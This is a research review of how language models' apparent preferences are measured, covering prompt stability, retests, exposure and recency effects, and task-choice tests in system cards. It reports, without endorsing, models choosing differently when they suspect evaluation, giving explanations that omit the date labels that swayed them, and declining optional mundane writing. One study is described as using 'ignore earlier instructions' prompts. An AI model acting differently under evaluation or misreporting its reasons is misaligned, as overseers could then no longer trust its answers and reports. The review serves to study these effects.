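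Leaving out the fifth of the versions that differed most, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's moved by less than 0.01 tokens. Claude Opus 5's varied by 0.86 tokens across the rewritten prompts and by 0.91 across the added sentences. It varied by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures measure spread, so it was the least stable.)

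Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steadier models calculate the gamble's average payoff, 10 tokens, and compare it with the sure amount. That calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased. Results from older models support this explanation, since those models came closer to the average payoff when they could write out their reasoning or see the amounts side by side, both of which make the calculation easier.

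If so, the stability comes from a method of solving the problem and need not reflect a lasting attitude to risk. It also did not extend to larger sums. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it gave up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. Testing dozens of versions of the $10 gamble would not have revealed this change.

Answers can also be this stable without calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote stories in which a bad outcome triggered a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models chose the safe option in these stories, and rewording changed their answers very little. Rewording changed answers several times as much in stories that left open whether to maximise a quantity or hold back. The tentative explanation is that answers are stable when a prompt leaves only one obvious rule to follow. A choice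 between inventing a creature and summarising a report has no such rule, so high stability there would be more surprising and better evidence of a preference.

### The same prompt weeks later

To measure how answers change over weeks, a researcher first needs to know how much they vary within a day. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days to rate the long-term effects of the same 40 presidential actions from −5 to 5. The ratings are judgements about policy, but the design would suit a study of preferences equally well.

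Two ratings of the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Ratings on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the actions, which changed every day but not within a day. Over the next 24 days the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except in Mistral's chatbot.

Mistral's answers changed abruptly mid-month, when the company moved users to a new version of its service. The ratings became milder, and stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different end date for its training data on six days, and its answers to other questions changed on the same days. The chat interfaces gave users little or no sign of these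 changes.

These were consumer chat products, whose makers can change the model or its instructions at any time. A researcher could avoid such changes by running a fixed set of weights on their own computer, but would then learn almost nothing from waiting to ask again. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed twelve models for more than 100 days. Vasilyev reports that it found both slow drift and sudden changes, some of which matched no known update.

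### The same prompt to an updated model

An update changes a model's weights, so agreement between the old and new versions is better evidence that a preference is robust. Disagreement shows that the new training produced a different preference, but the old one may still have been stable. *From Prompts to Constructs* therefore treats evidence of reliability as valid only for the version tested.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's models became less averse to risk over successive generations, even as their answers mostly became less sensitive to how the researchers put the question. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure amounts to neutrality, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model that takes the sure option in a tie switches between 9 and 10. Testing GPT-4.1 more thoroughly would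 not have predicted GPT-5.6's attitude to risk.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values shifted between generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and that the GPT models grew more alike. But in a study described in *From Prompts to Constructs*, GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores held steady for about four months and across two versions, although assigning the model a character in the prompt could still shift them.

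Two models can also give the same answers in an ordinary retest but differ in how easily prompts change those answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models towards political preferences in two or three stages, then tried to overturn the result, for instance by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing side's answer. Among models that ended with similar preferences, how easily such prompts changed their answers depended largely on the preference instilled in the first stage.

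Researchers may not be able to question a model again weeks later, because companies withdraw old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February and Grok 4.3 in July on the same conversations, and found that the two differed in which users they gave a political opinion to. By July, Grok 3 was no longer available to question further.

Unlike the other repetitions, an update can also change how familiar an option is to the model. An option too recent to appear in one model's training text may be common in its successor's. If the successor picks it less often, that is consistent with a novelty effect, but the update will have changed much else too. A researcher would need comparison options equally familiar to both models.

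### Does the model matter more than the wording?

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) conclude that changing the prompt changes the probabilities a model gives. They asked nine models with public weights how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports, then compared the sets of probabilities using a divergence measure that is 0 when two sets are identical. Changing the prompt for a single model produced divergences of 0.13 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes.

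The comparison is closer than those ranges suggest. The two largest Llama models, at 0.36, and the largest prompt effect, at 0.33, have overlapping margins of error. The Llama figures are also averages over 20 kinds of traveller. In a single context, the Llama models diverged by 0.17 to 0.33, and the Qwen and Mistral models by 0.14 to 0.28, about the same as the prompt effects.

However, the prompt changes in this comparison went well beyond wording. They altered the traveller's age, education or departure airport, all of which ought to affect the destination. When Huang and colleagues only paraphrased the prompt, their summary measures varied by about 10%. That figure is measured on a different scale, but it suggests that wording alone had a modest effect. Vasilyev's ratings point the same way, since chatbots from different companies differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, more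 than most of them changed in a month.

Lee's results look different partly because the models in that study had less room to disagree. All eight ranked universalism and security among their top three values, whereas a list of 300 airports allows many different favourites. Huang and colleagues also asked about the choices of an imagined traveller, so their finding may not hold for what a model picks when nobody tells it whose tastes to consider.

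## Experiments on exposure, familiarity and recency

Reordering, rewording and retesting do not change how new an option is to the model, so a test for a novelty effect has to vary the option's familiarity while keeping its content the same. A limited search found no study that does this in a test of a model's values. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on word choice, ratings, gambles, factual questions and search results. Together they touch on all four senses of novelty, and their effects are not all in the same direction.

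| What varies | What the models tend to do |
|---|---|
| How common a word is in English | Favour commoner words, weakly and with many exceptions |
| Whether an item has already appeared in the context | Rate it higher or lower, depending on the model |
| Whether an outcome was surprising | Follow it for one round, then mostly ignore it |
| Whether the model can see its own earlier answer | Repeat the answer |
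| Whether a text carries a recent or an old date | Favour the recent date |

### Rare and common words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". Common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

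Because pleasant words tend to be common, the study estimated the effects of commonness and pleasantness together:

score = a + b × log(frequency) + c × sentiment

Sentiment is a rating of how positive a word is, so b compares common and rare words that are equally pleasant. After controlling for sentiment, b was reliably above zero in only two of the ten models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

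The paper likens the result to the mere-exposure effect in people, but a simpler explanation is that the reward models score common words as more acceptable answers to almost any question. A high score for "worst" means that a word is a good answer to an unpleasant question, which has little to do with liking it. There were also exceptions to the pattern. For example, one model's highest-scoring answers to the "greatest" question included "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

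Reward models only grade answers. To find out which answers models give, Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 language models, eight times each. The main measure, surprisal, is higher the fewer of the other models' answers match a given answer a:

s(a) = −log₂( (n + 1) / (N + V) )

Here n is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers, with 15 different trees among them. An answer they gave 790 times scores 0.1 bits, and an answer none of them gave scores 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means an answer is half as common. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

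Three further measures show how a model differs from the rest. Modal avoidance is the share of its answers that are not the most common one, and the novel rate is the share that no other model gave. Self-distinctness is the number of different answers a model gives to a request divided by the number of times it receives that request. This shows whether an unusual model has unusual favourites or just varies a lot.

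Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. Phi-4's novel rate was 32%, while 27 models had a rate of zero. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. When American students listed trees for an earlier study, only 31% began with oak.

Word frequency explains little of this apparent strong pull towards the familiar. If models chose answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would make up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%. "Carrot" accounted for 92% of the vegetables, although "potato" is a more common word. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave. The models did tend to choose more common words more often within a category, but the average rank correlation was only 0.30.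 Frequency is also a crude measure of familiarity, because it does not capture how often texts give carrots as an example of a vegetable.

Training on example answers can make a model choose a word more often even when few of the examples contain it. Parikh tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from several stages of training. Before the model was trained on example answers, it never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts. Afterwards it picked the word in 27 of 198 attempts, although only 395 of about 2.15 million examples contained it. By the end of training, the rate had dropped to 2%.

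Asking for something unusual did not produce much variety either. Parikh asked 44 of the models to name an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Models apparently have standard examples of unusual things. A whimsical deep-sea creature may be one of them, and if so, a model that picks a task about one is choosing something that seems original but is very familiar to it.

The census provides little direct evidence about values, because a model can name a tree without preferring it. For preference tests, it mainly shows that word frequency is a poor measure of familiarity. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often people, places and other named things appear in OLMo's public training text, and found that models' judgements of popularity followed these counts more closely than popularity on Wikipedia. This suggests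 that such counts measure familiarity better, and researchers could use them to choose equally familiar options for a preference test, at least for models with public training text.

### Repeating or mentioning an option

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* comes closest to varying familiarity alone. Four models played a social media user and read five short feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. In the same conversation, each model then rated that statement and three it had not seen from 1 to 7. Each of the 100 statements served as the repeated one, so familiar and new statements had the same content on average.

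Besides truth, the models rated how important, interesting and positive the statements were. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of unseen ones.

| Model | Importance | Interest | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

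GPT-5-nano's interest score fell by a quarter of a point, a small change in the direction habituation would produce. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by twice as much, so researchers can't apply one correction for familiarity to every model.

Some of the change could come from the models staying consistent with their own earlier reactions rather than from familiarity. They could comment on or share each post, so by the end the context might contain five of their reactions to the repeated statement. The mix of other posts also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as the statements themselves.

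Mentioning an option once can change a model's choice. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open-weight models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. One product was correct, and the other either failed a requirement or cost more. Before the task, the models read a review that discussed only irrelevant aspects of one product, such as its packaging.

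A favourable review of the wrong product made the models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and an unfavourable review made them 17 points more likely. Which product was reviewed therefore mattered much more than what the review said. This is the opposite of a novelty effect, since the models moved towards the option they had already read about. But the review also made that option stand out, so the effect could be due to salience rather than familiarity.

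Reviews of the correct product did not help it in the same way, perhaps because the models already chose it about nine times out of ten without any review. That rate follows from Zheng and colleagues' report that misleading reviews more than doubled the wrong product's chances by adding about 11 points on average.

In another of the study's experiments, reading a neutral text about working arrangements made the models about 8 points more likely to favour remote work. A researcher who wants to make an option familiar therefore cannot assume that a neutral description won't change the model's preference.

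Passages that do carry a message have much larger effects, including in recent models. Zheng and colleagues asked eight models to choose between a more cautious and a less cautious action in everyday decisions, after showing them a story about either failures or reliable performance elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 made the less cautious choice 41% of the time with no story, about 1% after a story of failure and 83% after a story of success. A model may have good reason to change its choice after reading such a story, so these figures measure persuasion more than exposure.

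### Taking up other people's preferences

A few sentences in a prompt can give a model an apparent preference between options that are new to it because a researcher invented them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They added that people had preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The researchers swapped the two names in half the runs.

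The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the sure amount was also 10, taking it did not reduce the expected winnings, and 37.5% of runs took it in the currency other people liked but not in the other currency. When the sure amount was only 5, taking it halved the expected winnings, and the share of such runs fell to 17.0%.

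People might have some good reason for liking Tenits, so in a second study the models read that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which anyone would do if the currencies were equal. The effect was about as strong as in the first, and GPT-4o inferred a real preference for the currency in every reply the researchers examined. However, the models also read that people "tend to treat them differently", which supports that inference.

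Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, report that models were similarly drawn towards other people's choices on a simulated question-and-answer site. Both studies used older models, but the problem applies to familiarisation in general. If the text that introduces the sea-creature task mentions that anyone chose or enjoyed it, the model may later prefer the task because of that mention.

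### Surprise and the latest outcome

Most preference tests don't show a model the results of its choices. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two unexplained options, A and B, for 100 rounds. After each round, the models and people saw what both options had paid.

In one task, A always paid 0. B paid 1 point nine times out of ten and lost 10 points the rest of the time, so its average payoff was

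0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

The models nevertheless chose B in 74 to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and on how the prompt presented past results. In another task, the researchers reversed B's payoffs, so that it usually lost 1 point and occasionally gained 10. The models chose B in only 14 to 49% of those rounds, although it was now the better option on average. This suggests that a general taste for risk does not explain their choices in the first task.

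A simple rule, choosing whichever option paid more in the last round, accounts for much of this pattern. It leads to B about 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second. Across four tasks, it matched 78 to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. For GPT-4o mini in an ordinary chat, a different rule, repeating a choice after a gain and switching otherwise, matched more choices than this one, at 88%. A researcher who ran only one of the tasks could easily have mistaken a habit of following the latest result for a stable attitude to risk.

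The rare payoffs also test the effect of surprise. People were more likely to switch after a surprising result, even when the result was a reason not to switch. Those who had chosen A and then saw B lose 10 points switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after B had made its usual gain. The models instead avoided B in the round after its big loss, and had almost entirely returned to it by the round after that.

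Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that language models may lack this response because they have no expectations to violate. That seems too strong, since a model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The results show only that surprising outcomes did not affect these two models' choices the way they affected people's. A model might react differently to a surprising option. Both models are also old, and newer ones may keep better track of past results.

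### A model's own earlier choice

When a model makes the same choice several times in one conversation, it can see what it chose before. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seeing the earlier answer by hiding it. The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked again after giving them advice that supposedly came from another model. In half the cases, they replaced the model's first answer in the conversation with "xx".

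Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. Showing the answer also repeated one of the two options in the context, so some of the effect may come from repetition rather than from a bias towards the model's own choice.

These were factual questions, and a pull towards earlier answers might be weaker or stronger for matters of taste. If it does extend to taste, it could create the appearance of a preference where there is none. Suppose a model has no preference between the sea creature and the report, but repeats its previous pick 90% of the time. Over ten offers in one conversation, the chance that it picks the same option every time is

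0.9⁹ = 39%

With ten independent coin tosses, the chance of all ten landing the same way would be 0.2%. The model would often look completely consistent, but its favourite would change from one conversation to the next.

This pull also complicates any test for habituation. Offering the creature repeatedly should make it less new, which would lower the choice rate if novelty were responsible. But each time the model picks the creature, it becomes more likely to pick it again. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the choice rate steady even though both are present.

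An earlier choice can also change how a model describes the options. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) cites work by Zhuang and colleagues in which models described their chosen options as having good features that were not in the text, and interpreted neutral features in those options' favour. A model may therefore rate a task higher after picking it than it would have beforehand.

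### Dates as labels

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to search results, leaving the text otherwise unchanged, and asked seven models to rank the results by relevance. They gave the newest dates to the passages that a model had ranked lowest. With the dates added, the average date of the top ten passages moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years.

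That result is less convincing than it seems. The order of the dates was the reverse of the original ranking, so the top ten started with the oldest dates. Any reshuffling, even a random one, would have made them newer.

A second test has a similar problem. Researchers asked four models to choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and 9 to 25% of the choices reversed. Some of these choices may have been so close that any added text would have reversed them, and giving both passages the same date would have shown how many.

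In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recency labels by swapping them between texts. Six models picked the better of two texts, one labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels, keeping the texts and their order the same. If a model picks the first text 60% of the time when it is labelled 2025 and 44% of the time when it is labelled 1950, the effect of the label is 16 percentage points.

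For short stories, the labels shifted choices towards the newer date by 9 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 in GPT-4o and 71 in Claude 3 Haiku. For answers to factual questions, the shift was 13 to 37 points in the other five models. A preference for recent answers is easy to defend in science, where an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but harder to defend for stories.

Asking the models for their reasons would not have exposed the effect. Each model briefly explained its choice, and for the stories no model mentioned the dates in more than 5% of its explanations. For the factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but the labels still influenced both models.

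These are the clearest results in favour of newness, but they don't show that the models like new things, because the models were told to choose the better text and may have treated the date as evidence of quality. The swap also can't show whether the 2025 date helped a text or the 1950 date hurt it. A general taste for newness is less likely given another result from the study. When the notes gave the author's age instead of the date, the models favoured texts by an "old" author over texts by a "young" one.

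## Tests of which tasks a model would rather do

Anthropic tests its new models by having them choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked, and it publishes the results in their system cards. None of the exposure experiments offered this kind of choice. The harmless tasks that rank highest in Anthropic's tests tend to be unusual, complex and vividly described, so it is unclear which of these features the models respond to.

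### Elo ratings and the option to do nothing

For the test of Claude Opus 4, in which the deep-sea creature came near the top, Anthropic generated tasks that varied in difficulty, subject, type of work and likely effect on the world. It added some that left everything to the model, such as "Do anything you like", and some that let it opt out, such as "Do nothing". The model then worked through 75 rounds of paired tasks, and each choice changed the two tasks' Elo ratings. In the usual Elo system, the rules are

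expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_other − R)/400))

new R = R + K × (result − expected result)

R is the task's rating, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each change in the rating. If K is 32, a task with a lead of 382 points gains about 3 points for a win and drops about 29 for a loss. If the task wins 90% of the time, these gains and losses balance, so its lead stops growing at about 382 points.

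Only the gaps between ratings matter, so Anthropic could set zero at the average rating of the opt-out tasks. Ratings were negative for 87.2% of harmful tasks, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. A negative rating means the model would usually rather do nothing, though the margin may be small. For example, the model would still choose a task rated −50 over an average opt-out task 43% of the time.

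Novelty and vividness don't easily explain this aversion to harm. One of the lowest-rated tasks asked for a lethal engineered virus, which is at least as unusual and dramatic as a whimsical fish. Two other tasks begin "Create a step-by-step guide for", but the one about a cheap water filter was among the highest rated and the one about a deadly opioid was among the lowest.

Opus 4 also chose about 90% of the other tasks over the opt-out, but this is weaker evidence of its values. Training rewards a model for answering requests, so it may habitually pick almost any harmless task over doing nothing. Opus 4's other leanings were weaker. It favoured tasks that gave it a free choice and slightly favoured easy tasks over hard ones, but showed no consistent preference for any subject or type of work.

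### Difficulty, novelty and complexity rise together

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave only to selected partners, describes a larger test with 3,600 tasks. Anthropic based 3,170 of them on real requests to Claude. The other 430 covered special topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model explore subjects of its own choosing. Pairing every task once in each of fifty rounds would give 90,000 comparisons, about 1.4% of all possible pairs.

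A language model also rated each task on seven dimensions, including difficulty, which ran from 0 for looking something up to 10 for research. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any earlier model tested. It was also the only model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency. Its favourite tasks included working through ethical dilemmas, describing its own inner workings, and inventing worlds and languages. In one of the dilemmas, an employee at a drug company has evidence of hidden trial results but fears that reporting it could put about 340 colleagues out of work.

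Difficulty, however, was correlated with judged novelty (0.76) and judged complexity (0.83). Anthropic interprets the pattern as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, which is plausible, but a liking for novelty could produce the same pattern. If novelty alone drove the choices and had a correlation of 0.5 with the Elo ratings, difficulty would still have a correlation of 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 with them.

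A partial correlation estimates how strongly ratings (r) follow difficulty (d) among tasks that are equally novel (n):

r_rd·n = (r_rd − r_rn × r_dn) / √((1 − r_rn²)(1 − r_dn²))

Suppose the ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with difficulty and 0.45 with novelty. The partial correlations would be only 0.10 for difficulty and 0.25 for novelty. A set of 3,600 tasks is large enough for this analysis, but Anthropic does not report one. Even this analysis would not fully separate the two effects, because errors in the novelty ratings would cause some of novelty's effect to be attributed to difficulty.

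Anthropic also rewrote some of the favoured tasks. Mythos Preview liked inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as inventing languages, so its preference was probably not for languages as such. When the researchers reduced the invented language to a simple vocabulary list, the task lost much of its appeal. Anthropic concludes that the preference depends on complexity and novelty. But a vocabulary list is simpler, more familiar and less vivid, so this test cannot show which difference mattered.

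The model preferred designing an artwork about an animal's senses to designing a cheap water filter, although Opus 4 had rated similar versions of both tasks highly. In its explanations, it often dismissed practical tasks as redundant, for example because good guides already existed. If these explanations are accurate, the model may be judging how much its answer would add to what already exists, which is a kind of novelty that depends on the task's content. But the explanations may be inaccurate, since models in the experiment with date labels hardly ever mentioned the dates that had influenced their choices between stories.

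Internal measurements also suggest that surprise tends to accompany the tasks a model favours. Anthropic used probes to detect patterns of activity associated with emotion words just before the model began its answer. "Surprised" was among the three emotions most strongly correlated with the task ratings in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, at 0.42 to 0.58. For Mythos Preview, the top two were "awestruck" and "amazed", at about 0.5. Patterns for intense emotions went with higher ratings in all four models, but patterns for pleasant emotions did not do so consistently. These correlations do not show that surprise causes the choices, since a difficult or urgent request might activate the same patterns.

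### Rewording the question, and asking for a report

Anthropic repeated the Mythos Preview test with five other prompts. One was more casual and did not require the model to do the task it chose. Another said that other AI agents would complete the remaining tasks, and the other three asked which task seemed most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, except under the "helpful" prompt, whose ranking correlated at only 0.48 with the model's usual preferences, so the model was not simply choosing what it judged most helpful. However, rewording the question did not change how novel or vivid the tasks were.

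Eleos AI Research, an outside group whose findings appear in the same card, found that two earlier versions of Mythos Preview gave largely consistent reports of which tasks they preferred. Among harmless tasks, however, these reports only weakly predicted which tasks the models chose. The models tended to report a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

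Harmful tasks may explain part of the disagreement about how well the answers match. Suppose that two ways of asking have a correlation of r among harmless tasks and the same r among harmful ones. If a share q of the tasks is harmful and their average rating is D standard deviations lower in both tests, the overall correlation is

r_all = (r + q(1 − q)D²) / (1 + q(1 − q)D²)

With r = 0.3, q = 0.1 and D = 4, the overall correlation is 0.71. Two methods can therefore agree well across a set of tasks because both rank the harmful ones last, but agree poorly about the rest. This would not explain why Eleos found no preference for complex tasks in the model's actual choices. Differences in the versions tested and the tasks offered may explain that result. Until someone repeats both tests on the same tasks, the evidence that Mythos Preview favours complexity is mixed.

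Eleos also tested an opt-out in which it told the model that the user did not mind whether a task got done. The model then declined many requests to write upbeat corporate prose, which it would write without protest when instructed, but it did not do this with other mundane tasks. Making the task optional removes some of the pressure to be obliging, so a refusal is easier to interpret than the choice of "Do nothing" over a direct request.

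### Changing one property at a time

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) addresses the confound more directly. The researchers wrote families of tasks that differed in one respect, such as difficulty or what was at stake, and tried to keep everything else the same. They then measured how often each version beat a fixed set of reference tasks.

Every model's preference rose and then fell as tasks became harder. Mythos 5 preferred the hardest versions to the easiest, Opus 4.8 preferred the easiest, and Opus 5 had no clear preference between them. Anthropic summarises each curve of preference against difficulty by its slope, which can be misleading when the curve bends. If a model chose easy, medium and hard versions 40%, 60% and 40% of the time, the slope would be zero even though difficulty affected its choices.

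Generativity, which means inventing something rather than reproducing existing knowledge, had a more consistent effect in the newer models. Opus 5's preference for a task kept rising with generativity, even at the highest levels. It also preferred tasks with outcome agency, the freedom to decide how a task turns out.

A liking for generativity is easy to mistake for a novelty effect. A request for an original story calls for something new, but the request itself is familiar because users often make it. A model with a stable preference for invention should still like the tenth such request in a conversation. If its interest fades as the requests accumulate, their newness was at least part of the attraction. Anthropic does not report testing this.

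Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same design. The model again favoured invention and outcome agency. It slightly preferred harder tasks, but was more averse to the hardest ones than Mythos 5 was. It also favoured high stakes more than Opus 5 or Mythos 5 did. In a separate ranking of 3,640 tasks, those near the top included reasoning about AI alignment and introspection, mathematics problems with a deadline, and urgent requests for help. Mythos 5.1 did not share its predecessors' preference for inventing languages, but it still favoured invention in general, so the earlier interest in languages was probably one expression of a broader preference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

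Tight constraints were common among the tasks that Opus 5 rated much higher than earlier models did. One example was a history of physics in which Newton never wrote the *Principia*. Such a task is a puzzle, but it also combines familiar ideas in an uncommon way, so the high ratings could still reflect novelty rather than a stable preference for puzzles.

| Model | Controls that Anthropic describes | Controls that it does not describe |
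|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Tasks of varied difficulty, impact, subject and type; an opt-out baseline | Reversed order; reworded questions; equal novelty or vividness |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Six versions of the question; ratings of novelty and complexity; rewritten versions of some favourites | Reversed order; an opt-out baseline; separate estimates for difficulty and novelty |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Task families that vary one property; fixed reference tasks | Reversed order; an opt-out baseline; equal familiarity, length or vividness |

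The missing order control is probably the least serious gap, because random positions would mostly even out over 50 rounds. Anthropic varied the order in a separate Mythos Preview test that traded the model's welfare against its helpfulness. Vividness and familiarity are harder to keep constant, because writing a harder or more consequential version of a task usually means adding details. Anthropic does not explain how it checked that nothing else had changed.

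Aversion to harm is much better supported. It appeared in every model and had the largest consistent effect in the controlled families. For each other model tested, at least 80% of the fifty tasks that Opus 5 avoided most were also in the bottom tenth. Avoided tasks can be as vivid as the favourites. For example, one of Mythos Preview's lowest-rated tasks describes a car dealer who wants to wreck a customer's car overnight in revenge for a rolled-back odometer.

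### The same tasks in two answer formats

An independent researcher tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on twelve tasks. Ten were the examples that Anthropic published from the top and bottom of Opus 4's ranking. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models only had to choose a task, not carry it out.

In one format, the model could answer freely, and a second model identified which task it had picked, if any. In the other, it had to enter one of the two options in a fixed field. The researcher used five wordings and fitted the random utility model from the first section, with the utility of "Do nothing" set to zero.

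Each task's rating had the same sign in both models and both formats, but the sizes of the ratings often differed by a large amount. Both models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely, which made those ratings less certain. This uncertainty cannot explain all of the differences, because some were larger than the margins of error. Free answers also gave the models more room to reason before choosing.

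The agreement in sign is unsurprising, because five of the tasks were creative or useful and five were requests for help with things such as terrorism or Holocaust denial. Almost any model trained to refuse harmful requests would separate the two groups in the same way. A set of twelve ordinary tasks would have been a harder test.

The researcher then offered sequences of two tasks, using only the fixed format. If ratings add up, then

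u(x followed by y) = u(x) + u(y)

The ratings of the sequences rose with these sums but did not track them exactly. For GPT-5 mini, a straight-line fit predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the tasks the model most disliked and too high for sequences of tasks it was more neutral about. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks, so it could rate each of two tasks above doing nothing but rate the pair below it.

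One possible reason is that each extra task lowers the value of the sequence by an amount c, making it u(x) + u(y) − c. If x and y are worth 0.5 and 0.4 and the reduction is 1.2, the sequence is worth −0.3. The opt-out is then a zero point only for options of a given length. Additivity would not rule out a novelty effect, because a bonus for each unusual task would add up in the same way as the value of its content.

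### When the model recognises a test

Some of Claude Haiku 4.5's free answers showed that it had noticed the test. When asked to choose between Holocaust denial and a plan for extremist indoctrination, it refused both and described them as requests meant to test its cooperation. GPT-5 mini made no such remarks, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that suspects it is being evaluated may choose what it expects the evaluator to approve of, and might choose differently in ordinary use. This is another rival explanation for a preference. Unusual tasks may make the problem worse, because users rarely ask a model to choose between helping to cause a pandemic and writing a poem. Basing tasks on real requests, as Anthropic did for most of the Mythos Preview set, makes each task more believable, but the choice between two tasks is still odd. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges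 that awareness of evaluation may affect its welfare results, and that it cannot yet separate this effect from the model's character, tone or welfare.

A researcher could offer the model the same pair of tasks in an obvious questionnaire and in the middle of a realistic job, where both requests are pending and the model has time for only one. This would be better than comparing replies that mention a test with those that do not, because those two groups will often involve different tasks.

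### Finding preferences inside a model

Another researcher looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights. The model first chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 10,000, with about 15 comparisons for each task. The researcher then converted the choices into scores on a scale like the one in *Utility Engineering*. Repeating the whole procedure three times gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.94.

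The next step was to read these scores from the model's internal activity. The researcher gave the model one task at a time, with no alternative, and recorded the activity halfway through its layers at the marker that opens its turn to answer. This gives a long list of numbers, a, for each task. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted score = w · a + c

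The fitting chooses the weights w and the constant c to minimise

Σ_i (u_i − w · a_i − c)² + λ|w|²

Here u_i is the score of task i. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores. Given two tasks, it correctly predicted the model's choice 77% of the time. The ceiling was about 87%, because the fitted scores do not match the model's choices perfectly.

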